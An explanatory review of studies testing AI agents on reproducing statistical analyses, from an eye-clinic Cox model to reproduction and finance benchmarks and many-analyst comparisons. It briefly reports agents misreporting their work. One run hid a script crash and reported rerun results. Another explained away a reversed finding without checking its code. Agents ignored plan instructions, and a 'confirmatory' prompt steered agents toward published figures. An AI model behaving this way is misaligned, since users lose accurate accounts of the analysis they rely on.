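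Excluding people with no follow-up can remove real events from the analysis. Therneau and colleagues discuss a heart transplant study in which one patient died on the day of entry. The software does not accept an interval that starts and ends on day 0, so they record the death on day 0.5 to keep it in the analysis. A strict inequality on the letter score could also do more damage, because the definition of poor vision includes a score of exactly 35, and a rule of "< 35" would miss every eye whose score fell to 35 but no lower.

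Stating the eligibility rules precisely seems to have fixed the problem. Seven of the eight completed runs with a supplied plan included the correct 5,978 eyes. The other, a Cowork run, included 5,809, although Wu and colleagues write that all the completed runs matched.

### A hazard ratio in different units

The five runs that measured vision per letter reported a hazard ratio of 1.075. Hazard ratios multiply, so the equivalent for five letters is

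1.075⁵ ≈ 1.436,

which agrees with the original 1.434 as closely as the rounding allows. Eye doctors usually think in steps of five letters, because that is one line on the chart.

The calculation is correct, but a doctor who knows the published figure might read 1.075 as a 7.5% increase, where the original study found 43%. Wu and colleagues regard the choice of unit as showing a lack of clinical judgement. A user can easily prevent this problem by specifying the unit in the prompt.

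### A variable that should have been left out

The supplied plan told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the Cox model and explained why. According to Wu and colleagues, the agent included it anyway in every run that split the follow-up into intervals as the plan described. In four of the eight completed runs, the hazard ratio for starting vision fell to between 1.219 and 1.264, up to 15% below the original. In the other four it stayed close to 1.434, and the paper does not explain why the variable made so little difference in those runs.

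The number of injections is a difficult covariate because it depends on how long the clinic has treated the eye. An eye that reaches 70 letters in two months may have had two injections, while an eye that takes three years may have had twenty. If the model uses each eye's total, few injections will appear to cause fast improvement. Therneau and colleagues describe the same error in a breast cancer study that grouped patients by how much of their planned chemotherapy they eventually received. Patients who died early could not finish the course, so a low dose seemed to cause death. They write that the false result harmed patients, because it could encourage doctors to delay reducing the dose when the drugs were too toxic.

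Under Therneau and colleagues' rule, a covariate must not use information from the future. Analysts usually follow it by splitting each person's time into several rows, a layout called the counting-process format. In one of their examples, doctors measure a patient's creatinine on days 0, 90 and 120, and the patient dies on day 185. The data have three rows, for days 0–90, 90–120 and 120–185, and each row contains the latest creatinine value known at its start. An analyst can record the number of injections so far in the same way.

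Even adjusting for the number of injections given so far can distort the hazard ratio for starting vision, because starting vision may affect how many injections a patient gets, and the injections affect later vision.

Wu and colleagues suggest that language models reproduce a pattern they can see more reliably than they deliberately leave something out. This seems plausible, since a plan has to mention a variable to exclude it, and leaving it out produces no line of code that a reader could check against the plan.

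Including injection number did not clearly contradict the published study. The 2020 abstract lists it as a predictor of reaching 70 letters, with a hazard ratio of 1.12, so Fu and colleagues must have fitted at least one model that contained it. A note to the results in the evaluation describes it as a required variable that the agents failed to treat as changing over time. In these runs, the agents broke the plan they were given, but that is weaker evidence of a statistical mistake than the comparison with 1.434 suggests.

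### A concordance that was too good

The Cowork run with 5,809 eyes used Python instead of R. It split the follow-up into 83,088 rows and had a concordance of 0.867, compared with 35,949 rows and a concordance of 0.749 in the original.

Extra rows should not affect a correctly fitted Cox model. Therneau and colleagues explain that the program uses only one row per person at each event, so splitting the data changes only how they are stored. Wu and colleagues attribute the higher concordance to the excessive splitting and to differences between software libraries. The Python code probably treated each row as a separate eye when it calculated concordance.

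To see how that could raise the figure, suppose one eye reaches 70 letters and the analyst compares it with two others that were still waiting. The model ranks one pair correctly and the other wrongly, so the concordance is 1/2. If the waiting eye in the correct pair has four rows and the code counts each row as a separate pair, the concordance becomes 4/5. Eyes that wait for years have the most rows, and many started with poor vision, so the model easily ranks them correctly.

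A user would probably welcome the 0.867, since it suggests a better model. The row count would have been a better warning, but only to someone who knew roughly how many rows to expect.

In the same run, the agent also reversed the result for how long eyes kept good vision. The event in that analysis is losing good vision, so a hazard ratio above 1 is bad, whereas it is good when the event is reaching 70 letters. The agent reported that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time. Wu and colleagues traced this to an error in the code, so the text accurately described a wrong result. The agent called the finding paradoxical but offered an explanation instead of checking the code.

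### Why good plans did not ensure correct code

All nine plans that the agent wrote for itself included the Kaplan-Meier estimate and the Cox model. They also contained suitable additions, such as a competing-risks model, which accounts for events, like stopping treatment, that can prevent the outcome from being observed. The plans differed more in their details, but the more detailed ones did not lead to better code.

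A Chat run wrote the most precise plan, which specified entering vision in the model in steps of five letters and leaving out the number of injections. Its script instead entered vision as categories and crashed. The agent fixed the script and reported results from the rerun without mentioning the crash. Cowork 2 wrote the most detailed plan and also excluded the number of injections, but its code included that variable, which gave a hazard ratio of 1.329. Cowork 1 wrote the least specific plan, yet it selected the correct 5,978 eyes and obtained a hazard ratio of 1.427.

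This shows that an agent can write a correct instruction and then break it in the same session, but nine runs are too few to show that plan quality is unrelated to code quality. Wu and colleagues suggest that models generate language and code by functionally distinct processes, though they allow for other explanations, such as limits on how much text a model can process at once. The first explanation is doubtful, because the same model writes both the plan and the code as text. A simpler explanation is that nothing in the process made the agent compare its finished model formula with the plan.

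Some errors also came from decisions a plan may leave open, such as whether a boundary value counts. In one plan, the number of injections "may be used", which allows using it or leaving it out. Wu and colleagues recommend avoiding such wording and comparing the formula with the plan line by line. They argue that this checking takes up much of the time an agent saves, although they report no timings.

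### Why repeated runs agreed on the same error

Getting the same result from three runs of the agent doesn't show that the analysis is sound, because all three can have the same flaws. In Code mode, all three runs with their own plan gave 5,794 eyes, a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter and a concordance of 0.749. Their plans were also nearly identical and had the same gaps.

Repeating an analysis reveals only the errors that vary from run to run. If an agent makes a mistake in 90% of its runs, three runs will all contain it about 73% of the time (0.9³), and their agreement will look like confirmation. Changing the set-up can help more. Two of the three Cowork runs found 5,978 eyes, so a user who compared Cowork with Code would have had reason to check the eligibility rule.

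This would not have worked for the number of injections, which the agent wrongly included in all three modes. But in that case the hazard ratios fell into two groups, around 1.25 and around 1.43, and a user who compared several runs would have noticed. The user would still have needed to read the code to find out which group followed the plan.

### The written conclusions

The agent's summaries mostly matched its own output, with little sign of invented numbers. A clinician then assessed the 17 longer write-ups for interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the original article. Eight were satisfactory on all three, seven had minor problems and two had serious ones, including the run that got the duration of good vision backwards.

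The other, Cowork 3 with its own plan, reported that the drug aflibercept was better than ranibizumab at getting eyes to 70 letters, although the original study found no such difference. Its hazard ratio for starting vision was 1.427, close enough to the published value to reassure a user who checked only that number.

The comparison between drugs is fragile because a difference between them may partly reflect changes in care over time. The hospital introduced aflibercept in October 2013, according to eyedata's *Twelve years neovascular AMD survival data*, the documentation for an R package that includes the dataset. Patients who began treatment earlier started on ranibizumab. Another run found no significant drug effect on any outcome, which also differed from the original article.

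A good write-up could still describe an incorrect analysis. Chat 2, Chat 3 and Code 2 were all rated satisfactory throughout, although each left out 184 eyes.

### What changed when agents ran diagnostics

A Cox model assumes proportional hazards, which means each hazard ratio stays the same throughout follow-up. If starting vision matters a lot in the first few months but very little after three years, a single hazard ratio of 1.43 is an average that may describe neither period well. Analysts can test the assumption with Schoenfeld residuals, which show whether a predictor's effect changes over time.

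None of the original runs tested it. One Code run mentioned the assumption in its text but wrote no code to check it. The agents also did not check whether their predictors overlapped. The usual measure of overlap is the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of one predictor's variation that the other predictors explain. If treatment period and the other covariates explained 75% of the variation in which drug patients received, the VIF would be 4 and the standard error of the drug effect would double. Wu and colleagues did find moderate overlap between drug and treatment period.

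In a follow-up, the researchers told the agent to run diagnostics and resolve any violations, and it ran the checks in 17 of 18 runs. They describe these as overlap checks in one place and as tests of proportional hazards in another, so the rate for each is uncertain. Either way, the agent could run the checks but had not run them unprompted. The main text does not report how much the estimates changed afterwards, so the follow-up is better evidence that agents can run diagnostics on request than that they can fix the violations they find.

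### Faults in the reference analysis

Wu and colleagues tested the original Cox models and found that several important variables, including starting vision, violated the proportional hazards assumption. An agent that noticed this and estimated separate hazard ratios for early and late follow-up would have produced a better analysis but would not have matched 1.434, so the comparison favoured agents that repeated a weakness in the reference.

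The original code also left out the correction for patient-level clustering. The omission may matter less here than it did for the clinic's repeated appointments, because Therneau and colleagues say that splitting one person's follow-up into rows does not by itself require the correction in a Cox model. The correction is necessary if a person can have the event more than once or if their intervals overlap. Fu and colleagues used only one eye per patient, and an eye can reach 70 letters for the first time only once, so the correction would probably change little for that outcome.

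Some differences from the published results were unavoidable. The public data give age in bands, whereas the original study used exact ages, so no agent could have exactly reproduced its hazard ratio of 0.88 per five years of age. *Insights from survival analyses during 12 years of anti-VEGF therapy* (2020), the abstract posted with the data, also contains at least one mistake, giving the time to good vision as 2.0 years in its results and 2.9 years in its conclusions.

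Three of the five evaluators had worked on the original study, and one of its authors confirmed the checks of the agents' code. They therefore knew the right answer in detail, but they were also partly judging the agents against their own earlier choices. The evaluation covers one cleaned dataset and one model, and Anthropic has since released newer ones. Three runs per combination are too few to estimate how often each error occurs, and the modes differ in their tools as well as their freedom, so the results do not show which mode is best.

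Wu and colleagues also checked whether Claude could have recalled the published results. Without any files, it gave the correct cohort size of 5,978 and a hazard ratio of 1.43, possibly using web search, but could not give the column names in the raw data or the original code. In the analysis runs, however, Claude reported 5,794 eyes and, in one case, a hazard ratio of 1.329, so it was reporting what its code produced even when it could have recalled the published number.

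## How often AI matches a known analysis

Wu and colleagues judged their agent against one published study, and other researchers have made the same comparison for hundreds of published results. An agent's performance depends on how much of the analysis it is given. In the easiest task, the agent gets the original data and code and only has to make the code run. In a harder task, it gets the data and a description of the methods and has to write the code itself. In the hardest task, it gets only the data and a question, so it also has to decide what to calculate.

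For the clinic's reminder study, the agent might run the statistician's script, write its own from the sentence "we regressed missed appointments on reminders", or start with only the question "do reminders work?" An agent that runs the script perfectly could still count late cancellations as missed appointments when given only the question.

### Rerunning supplied code

SocSci-Repro-Bench, the June 2026 benchmark with ten impossible tasks, tests whether agents can rerun other people's code. Alizadeh and colleagues took 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. In a typical task, the agent has to report a coefficient or a value shown in a plot. For all but the impossible tasks, the researchers kept only results that were identical in three manual runs, so faults in the original code should not count against the agent.

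Old code often fails on a new computer because it refers to folders on its author's machine or needs packages that are missing or have changed. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 repaired every such problem and got 93.4% of tasks right. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1% right, even though its prompt included extra guidance on writing a script that would run. It gave no answer to 17.8% of tasks and a wrong answer to about 20%.

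The benchmark removes titles and names from the files to make it harder for agents to recall the published results. Claude Code could identify the title, authors, journal and year of only 11.1% of the papers. Results on an older benchmark, CORE-Bench, suggest that this precaution matters. On its 28 social science papers, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see titles and authors. Without them, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. Most of Codex's drop came from tasks it no longer completed. It may previously have answered them without running the code, or the code may have become harder to run after the names were removed.

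These scores are still far above those of earlier systems. In 2024, the best agent solved 19% of the tasks in the hardest tier of CORE-Bench, which also covers medicine and computer science.

Alizadeh and colleagues then added the original article to each folder. In a further test, they also used a confirmatory prompt, telling the agent to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the article's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

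| What the agent had | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4 | 62.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Data, code and article | 94.5 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Data, code, article and confirmatory prompt | 94.1 | 74.1 | 70.0 | 60.0 |

There is no sign that the confirmatory prompt lowered Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks when it had the article. Accuracy was 63.3% with an ordinary prompt and 70% with the confirmatory one. The paper reports a drop from 100% to 70%, but the 100% comes from runs without the article. Codex did get worse with the confirmatory prompt, from 27 correct answers out of 30 to 18.

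The same prompt improved Codex's overall accuracy, mainly because Codex gave up on only 0.5% of tasks instead of 12.2%. Telling an agent to keep working until the code runs would probably produce much of the same improvement without giving it a result to aim for.

### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

Agents rarely match a known result exactly when they have to write the code. In their immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) five levels of information, from the research question alone to the full methods and code. Given only the methods, the agents matched about 1% of the 72 coefficients exactly, but 69% and 78% on sign and significance.

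In a condition called "Model + Results", which supplied the regression specification but no code, sign and significance agreed for more than 91% of coefficients. Claude Code had almost no exact matches, while Codex averaged 39.4% over five runs. Two of those runs matched at least 95.8% of coefficients exactly, and the other three matched almost none. The two successful runs had probably found the original Stata routine and rounding rule, while the others used their own versions in Python.

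Much of the remaining gap came from four choices that appear in neither the article nor its supplement:

- how to treat the "no answer" code in the 1996 income data
- whether to count people outside the labour force, such as pensioners, as not self-employed or as missing
- how to reduce the education codes, which differed between the 1996 and 2006 surveys, to three levels
- which country to leave out as the baseline for the country indicators

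The first three can change who is in the analysis, because a regression normally drops anyone with a missing value. The sample for a single outcome varied by up to about 1,000 people between runs. The choice of baseline country probably matters least, since it normally leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

A somewhat different sample will often change the third decimal place but not the sign or significance. An odds ratio of 1.131 would count as a miss if the article had 1.128, although no reader would interpret the two differently. The original Stata script specifies all four choices, but a human analyst with only the article would also have to guess them. The low exact-match rate therefore mostly reflects poor documentation. The 22% to 31% of coefficients with a different sign or significance are more worrying, because those differences could change a conclusion.

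*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (April 2026) tested agents on 48 papers in economics and political science that people had already reproduced. The agents received a description of the methods without any results, and a blank copy of each table to fill in. They got the sign right for 75% to 91% of estimates. Agreement on sign alone is easier to reach than it sounds, because guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68% of the coefficients.

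The 75% and the 91% both came from GPT-5.4, run in two harnesses. OpenCode, the harness that reached 91%, used far more computation and read many more files. Both percentages count only the coefficients that the agent produced. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced 86% of all the coefficients, so it got the right sign for about 78% of the total (0.91 × 0.86).

Repeated runs often gave different numbers. The researchers had Claude Code and Codex attempt 20 of the papers three times each. In 25% to 32% of the comparisons between two runs, the results differed by more than half the width of the original 95% confidence interval.

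The study also used a model to trace errors to their sources. The most common source was an article that described the original code incompletely or incorrectly. For example, one dataset used numbers for political parties, and the article did not say which number meant the Democrats. Claude Code guessed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly guessed 200. Human reviewers confirmed only 33 of 49 explanations from the model, so the ranking of error sources is tentative.

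*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could reproduce 20 studies based on SEER, a large US cancer registry. The paper split the studies' findings into 2,190 claims, such as the mean age at diagnosis for one type of breast cancer. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims, and missing data were the main obstacle. Rates for individual studies ranged from 53.3% to 99.5%.

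The causes of the 420 failures, which a model classified and the researchers reviewed, were:

| Cause | Claims |
|---|---|
| Missing or revised data | 251 |
| Agent error | 48 |
| Article did not fully specify the analysis | 47 |
| Original software unavailable | 28 |
| Cause unclear | 26 |
| Suspected error in the benchmark | 20 |

Some of the original data no longer exist in the same form. For example, the registry removed Detroit from its releases in April 2022, so nobody can exactly rebuild some patient groups from the current files. Agent errors affected only 2.2% of all claims. In most of these errors, the agent departed from the reported method or chose the wrong patients.

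The test may overstate how well the agent would do in ordinary work, for two reasons. The agent had the article, including the results, so it could compare its figures with the published ones and try again when they differed. A numerical claim also counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the original. For a mean age of 63, that allows anything from about 60 to 66, which would be a large difference between two groups of patients.

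### Comparisons with statisticians and statistical software

Several studies for medical researchers give a model a dataset, tell it which calculation to run, and compare its answer with that of a statistician or a standard statistical package. The user has already chosen the method, so these studies mostly test whether the model can carry it out.

Current models usually get simple calculations right. *Can large language models accurately compute descriptive statistics from structured datasets?* (Sebo and Wang, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Stata on means, medians, quartiles and similar figures. The two models gave identical answers, matching Stata on 576 of 624 results. The data were about cars and the climate of American cities, so the study is weak evidence of how the models would handle the peculiarities of medical records.

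The other 48 were all quartiles, for which statisticians use several definitions. One file lists the prices of 74 cars. For the first quartile, Stata takes the 19th price in order, which is 4,195. The models instead calculated a position of 1 + 73 × 0.25 = 19.25, a quarter of the way from the 19th price to the 20th (4,296). This gives

4,195 + 0.25 × (4,296 − 4,195) = 4,220.25.

Both answers are valid, and the models reproduced Stata's figures when the researchers told them which definition to use.

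In *Statistical Consistency in Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Computations*, Strale, German and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with SPSS 31.0 on 14 procedures using health data. The two agreed closely on correlations, t-tests and regressions. Their results differed more on more complicated procedures, which handle several factors (factorial ANOVA), repeated measurements (repeated-measures ANOVA) or several outcomes at once (MANOVA).

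In *SPSS 31.0 Versus GPT-5.5* (Strale, German and colleagues, 2026), the same team tested 13 further procedures, including logistic regression, Kaplan-Meier estimates and a Cox model. Most results were identical, and none of the differences affected statistical significance. But every prompt named the test and the variables, so GPT-5.5 chose neither. The agent in the eye study could also fit a Cox model, but its errors came from decisions such as which eyes to include and which variables to leave out.

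Ramadanov, Jaeger and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement between ChatGPT and human-derived multilevel meta-analyses*, compared GPT-5 with a human statistician by having each recalculate seven meta-analyses of hip treatments from the same tables, with the same instructions. A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies into one estimate, and a multilevel one allows for several results from the same study. For the 23 outcomes measured on a continuous scale, the median difference between GPT-5's estimates and the statistician's was 8.6%. Ramadanov and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT can approximate such analyses.

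The individual results are less encouraging. GPT-5 was within 15% of the statistician on all 13 continuous outcomes in four of the meta-analyses, but differed by more than 25% on all ten in the other three. In one of these three, it gave 10.38 for the average tilt of the pelvis before surgery, the average after surgery and the change between the two, where the statistician had 8.13, 6.81 and 0.81. In another, it gave 6.33 for three hip scores that the statistician put between 79 and 88.

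Ramadanov and colleagues attribute the large differences to problems in the input tables, such as mismatched scales. But GPT-5 gave identical answers for different outcomes, which suggests that it analysed the same numbers each time. Anyone reading the three pelvic results together could have seen that they were impossible.

The paper also reports a Bland–Altman analysis, a standard way to measure agreement between two methods. It takes the average difference and extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side, to show the range in which most differences should fall. Here the range is

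−13.04 ± 1.96 × 40.52, or about −92 to 66.

Many of the outcomes are scores out of 100, so a range this wide would be useless for predicting how far a new result might be from the statistician's. The figure also mixes outcomes measured in different units, so it is hard to interpret.

Even where the pooled estimates were close, GPT-5 often understated the uncertainty. For the time patients spent in traction, GPT-5 estimated 53.3 (95% interval 52.2 to 54.4) and the statistician estimated 55.9 (39.0 to 72.8). For four outcomes where the two estimates were within 9% of each other, the statistician's test found a significant difference between surgical methods and GPT-5's did not. A surgeon choosing between operations would care more about that test than about the pooled average. GPT-5 is now an old model, and the study does not show whether newer ones make the same errors.

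### The newest models on financial analysis

Early agents did poorly when they had to plan an analysis themselves. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite best scores of 32.4% on ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 tasks from published research, and 34.1% on DSBench, which has 466 tasks from data science competitions. These scores come from 2024 models and are a poor guide to current agents.

Two finance benchmarks from late 2026 tested much newer models. Their tasks are mostly valuations and forecasts rather than statistical estimates, so they are only indirect evidence about statistical work, but they show what goes wrong when an agent has to turn a long set of instructions and files into a complete analysis.

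*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a workbook with instructions, assumptions and questions, and has to build a financial model that answers the questions. The best agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, passed 16% of the tasks, but to pass, a workbook also has to meet most of 128 other criteria for things like layout and ease of checking.

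Numerical accuracy is closer to what the other studies measured. The best agent on this measure got every answer right in 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder, and in 45% of the hard ones. Poeltl and colleagues expect even experienced modellers to find the hard tasks challenging, but report no human scores.

One task requires a company's accounts for each of 3,653 days, a valuation and the answers to 130 questions. Each calculation is simple. For example, one type of cost arises only from Monday to Friday, but its daily average is taken over all seven days. If the average is $100, the weekly total is $700, so the model has to charge $140 on each weekday. An agent that charges $100 gets a weekly total of $500, and the error carries over into every later balance.

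Only Claude Fable 5.1, working in Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly. Seven agents misread the same question, which asked for the cash-flow movement in share capital (26.4 million). They reported the balance (933.6 million) instead.

Poeltl and colleagues sorted the attempts with wrong answers by cause. In 44% of them, the AI misread the instructions, for example by paying a full monthly salary twice a month. In another 28%, it showed poor professional judgment, for example by comparing a profit figure that included other income with a budget figure that left it out. Technical failures accounted for 15%, faulty construction of the model for 11%, and missing plausibility checks for 2%.

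Among the 12 Claude and GPT agents, misreading and poor judgment together caused 85% of the wrong attempts, compared with 52% among the eight others. Technical and construction errors together caused 13% in the first group and 47% in the second. Poeltl and colleagues also found that the stronger agents made no fewer errors of reading and judgment than the weaker ones, which the shares alone could not show, because a share can grow when other errors become rarer. The agents' own checks helped little. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which an average always does.

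Inputs were a particular weakness for the models in *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026), a November benchmark by the company Julius Research. It tested 22 model configurations on 21 private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average. Each task comes with about 19 files, such as emails, contracts and spreadsheets, which may contradict each other. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 57.6% of the grading criteria. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 54% and 55%, too close to Astra for the test to separate them. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 45.6%, although it cost the most per task.

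Each task has 84 criteria on average, covering the agent's working as well as its answer, and one early mistake can make the agent fail many of them. These scores therefore do not mean that the best model got more than half of the analyses right.

The agents often used the wrong inputs in otherwise correct calculations. In a lending task, they used the wrong earnings subtotal to calculate how much a company could borrow. In another task, they applied a drug royalty's payment rules correctly, but to a forecast that left out an entire sales channel. Rerunning the code would not reveal either error, so a reviewer has to compare the inputs with the source files.

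The agents also found important facts but did not use them. In an acquisition task, the buyer could move the closing date to lower the required offer by $1.25 million. Several attempts by the leading models noted that the buyer had the right to choose the date, but none found the saving.

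## Agreement with experts when several analyses are defensible

The comparisons so far treat one published analysis as the right answer. When several analyses are defensible, a second expert might also have reached a different answer. A fairer test is whether an agent differs from experts more than the experts differ from one another.

### How far experts agree

Three many-analyst studies show how much experts disagree. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on football referees and asked whether dark-skinned players get more red cards than light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

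Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh and colleagues report that only 8 of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. The share of a team's results that favoured the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions, so teams with similar estimates could reach different conclusions.

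In the largest of the three, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) gave 164 finance teams 720 million trades in European stock-index futures and asked how six quantities had changed over time. *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) lists the spread of the answers. The middle half of the teams' estimates ran from −3.5% to −2.4% a year for clients' share of trading, and from −18.2% to 3.2% a year for clients' trading revenue. The extremes were absurd, with one team reporting a change of −6,275,383% a year in clients' trading costs.

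A single expert is a weak standard when experts disagree this much. If someone picks two of the 29 football teams at random, the chance that they agree on significance is

(20 × 19 + 9 × 8) / (29 × 28) ≈ 0.56.

An agent as good as these teams would therefore match one expert's verdict only about 56% of the time. On the immigration question, an agent could agree with 64 of the 72 teams (89%) without analyzing the data, as long as it never answered "supported".

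Comparing an agent's answer with the whole range of expert answers avoids this problem but creates others. An answer can easily fall within a wide range, and many experts can make the same mistake.

### Six questions for 150 agents

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the design of the finance study with AI agents instead of people. They had 150 Claude Code agents, 100 with Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6, analyze ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The data had about 7 billion rows. Gao and Xiao later published an updated account in *When AI Analysts Disagree*.

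Each agent had to choose how to measure six features of the market, estimate the average change per year and write a report. The agents worked in isolation because in trial runs they had found and copied each other's results. The experiment, including two later rounds of revision, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The human study took about 27 person-years of work.

The table shows the interquartile range (IQR), the width of the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points per year. It also shows the choice that explained the most variation and the IQR among agents that made the same choice. For market efficiency, two choices explained about the same amount of variation, and the table lists one of them.

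| Question | Median change per year | IQR | Most important choice | Variance explained | IQR with that choice fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Type of measure | 16% | 1.45–2.73 |
| Quoted spread | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% | 0.003–0.11 |
| Realised spread | 4.75% | 5.28 | Weight given to each trade | 14% | 1.26–3.26 |
| Trading volume | 5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% | 0.11–0.25 |
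| Volatility | 3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% | 0.005–0.12 |
| Price impact | −10.31% | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% | 1.35–2.59 |

The agents agreed most when the instructions defined the quantity precisely. The instructions defined the quoted spread as the difference between the best buying and selling prices, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen. The agents had to choose their own measures of trading volume and price impact (how much trades move prices), and their estimates of these varied the most.

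Defining a measure did not always produce agreement. The instructions also defined the realised spread, which is roughly what a dealer earns on a trade after the price has moved. But they did not specify whether larger trades should count for more, and the IQR was still 5.28.

These differences were large compared with sampling error. Sampling error alone would have produced an IQR of about 1.35 times the standard error. The actual IQR was more than 3 times the median agent's standard error on four of the six questions, and 15 times on one. A user who relied on the confidence interval from a single run would have been far too confident in the result.

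### Dollars or shares

Trading volume is the clearest case. Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found that it rose by about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it fell by about 4.6% a year. Both answers are correct because the price of SPY rose enough to outweigh the fall in shares traded. For example, if traders exchange 100 million shares a day at $200 and years later 70 million a day at $400, the number of shares falls by 30% while their value rises by 40%, from $20 billion to $28 billion.

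With 40% of the agents near −4.6% and 60% near 6.1%, the lower quartile falls in one group and the upper quartile in the other. The IQR is therefore simply the gap between the groups:

6.09 − (−4.60) = 10.69.

The IQR was 0.25 among agents that used dollars and 0.11 among those that used shares. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a user who looked only at p-values would have had no reason to doubt any of them.

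The IQR can also hide such a split. If only 20% of the agents had counted shares, and so reported the opposite trend, both quartiles would have fallen in the dollar group and the IQR would have been close to zero. A plot of all the estimates would show both groups.

The two groups had different estimands, so they arguably did not disagree. A user could have prevented the split by adding one word to the question. Gao and Xiao recommend running a group of agents before a study begins to find such ambiguities while they are still easy to fix.

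Most disagreements have no such simple fix. For market efficiency, some agents used autocorrelation, which measures whether one price change predicts the next. Others used a variance ratio, which compares price movements over long and short intervals. Agents that used autocorrelation still disagreed among themselves as much as the whole group did. The median was +1.6% a year among those that ignored the sign of the autocorrelation and −0.6% among those that kept it.

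Differences between estimates from the immigration data are even harder to explain. Alizadeh and colleagues found that 15 of the most influential analytic decisions together explained only 4% of the variation in the human teams' estimates. The agents run by Bertran and colleagues also varied in several ways at once, including how many covariates they used, which regression method they chose and how they calculated standard errors.

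### Written reviews and top-rated reports

After the agents had finished, Gao and Xiao tested two ways of bringing their results closer together. First, two AI reviewers, one Sonnet and one Opus, rated each report and described its main weaknesses, and the agent that wrote it revised its work. Every agent then received the five highest-rated reports and revised its work again. The table shows the IQR at each stage.

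| Question | Working alone | After AI review | After top-rated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

After reading the reviews, 42% of the agents changed a measure and 44% changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point. But each agent received different criticisms, so the changes did not move the estimates in a common direction. On trading volume, 41% of the agents moved towards the median and 40% moved away from it. Over all six questions, 28% of estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away.

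The reviewers' task probably contributed, because their instructions asked for the weaknesses of one report at a time. A reviewer can't settle whether volume means dollars or shares by looking for faults in a report that uses dollars. Human teams in the finance study did converge, and the IQR fell by 47% over four stages of feedback, but only one of their questions was the same.

The top-rated reports had more effect because every agent saw the same five. Four of these reports measured price impact trade by trade, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used the Amihud ratio, a common alternative, switched to this method. The remaining difference between agents on quoted spreads almost disappeared.

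To measure trading volume, two of the five reports used dollars, two used shares and one used the number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure, and the IQR was the same as at the start. This is strong evidence that the agents were imitating the reports and not weighing the reasons for each measure. The prompt encouraged this somewhat, since it described these reports as the highest rated and asked for another revision.

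Imitation also widened two of the spreads. On market efficiency, 62 agents switched from autocorrelation to the variance ratio. Some copied a version that kept the sign and found a rise of about 5.5% a year, while others ignored the sign and found almost no change. On volatility, nearly all the agents added the same adjustment for the unusual years 2020 and 2022, which gave different results depending on whether the agent had used logarithms.

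Where the estimates converged, they did not necessarily become more accurate. AI reviewers had chosen the top-rated reports and may have preferred the methods that their own models tend to use.

### Agents and human teams on the same question

The SPY study had no human teams to compare with, but Alizadeh and colleagues did, because they gave agents the immigration question that the 73 teams had answered. They ran Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) 20 times each with a neutral prompt and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. The hypothesis predicts negative effects.

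| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications fitted | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Average per team or run | 17 | 53 | 18 |
| Significant negative effects | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| No significant effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significant positive effects | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Verdict of "supported" | 8 of 72 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The human verdicts in the last row are from the full study. Each team or run counts equally in the percentages of effects, however many specifications it fitted.

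No significant effect was the most common result for the human teams, Claude Code and Codex alike. The distributions of estimates were also similar for most of the seven outcomes. Claude Code's distribution differed significantly from the human teams' for housing, health and an overall index of support for social policy, and Codex's differed for old-age support and the overall index. Claude Code also found far fewer positive effects than the human teams did, so a reader of its runs would have seen less of the uncertainty about the effect's direction.

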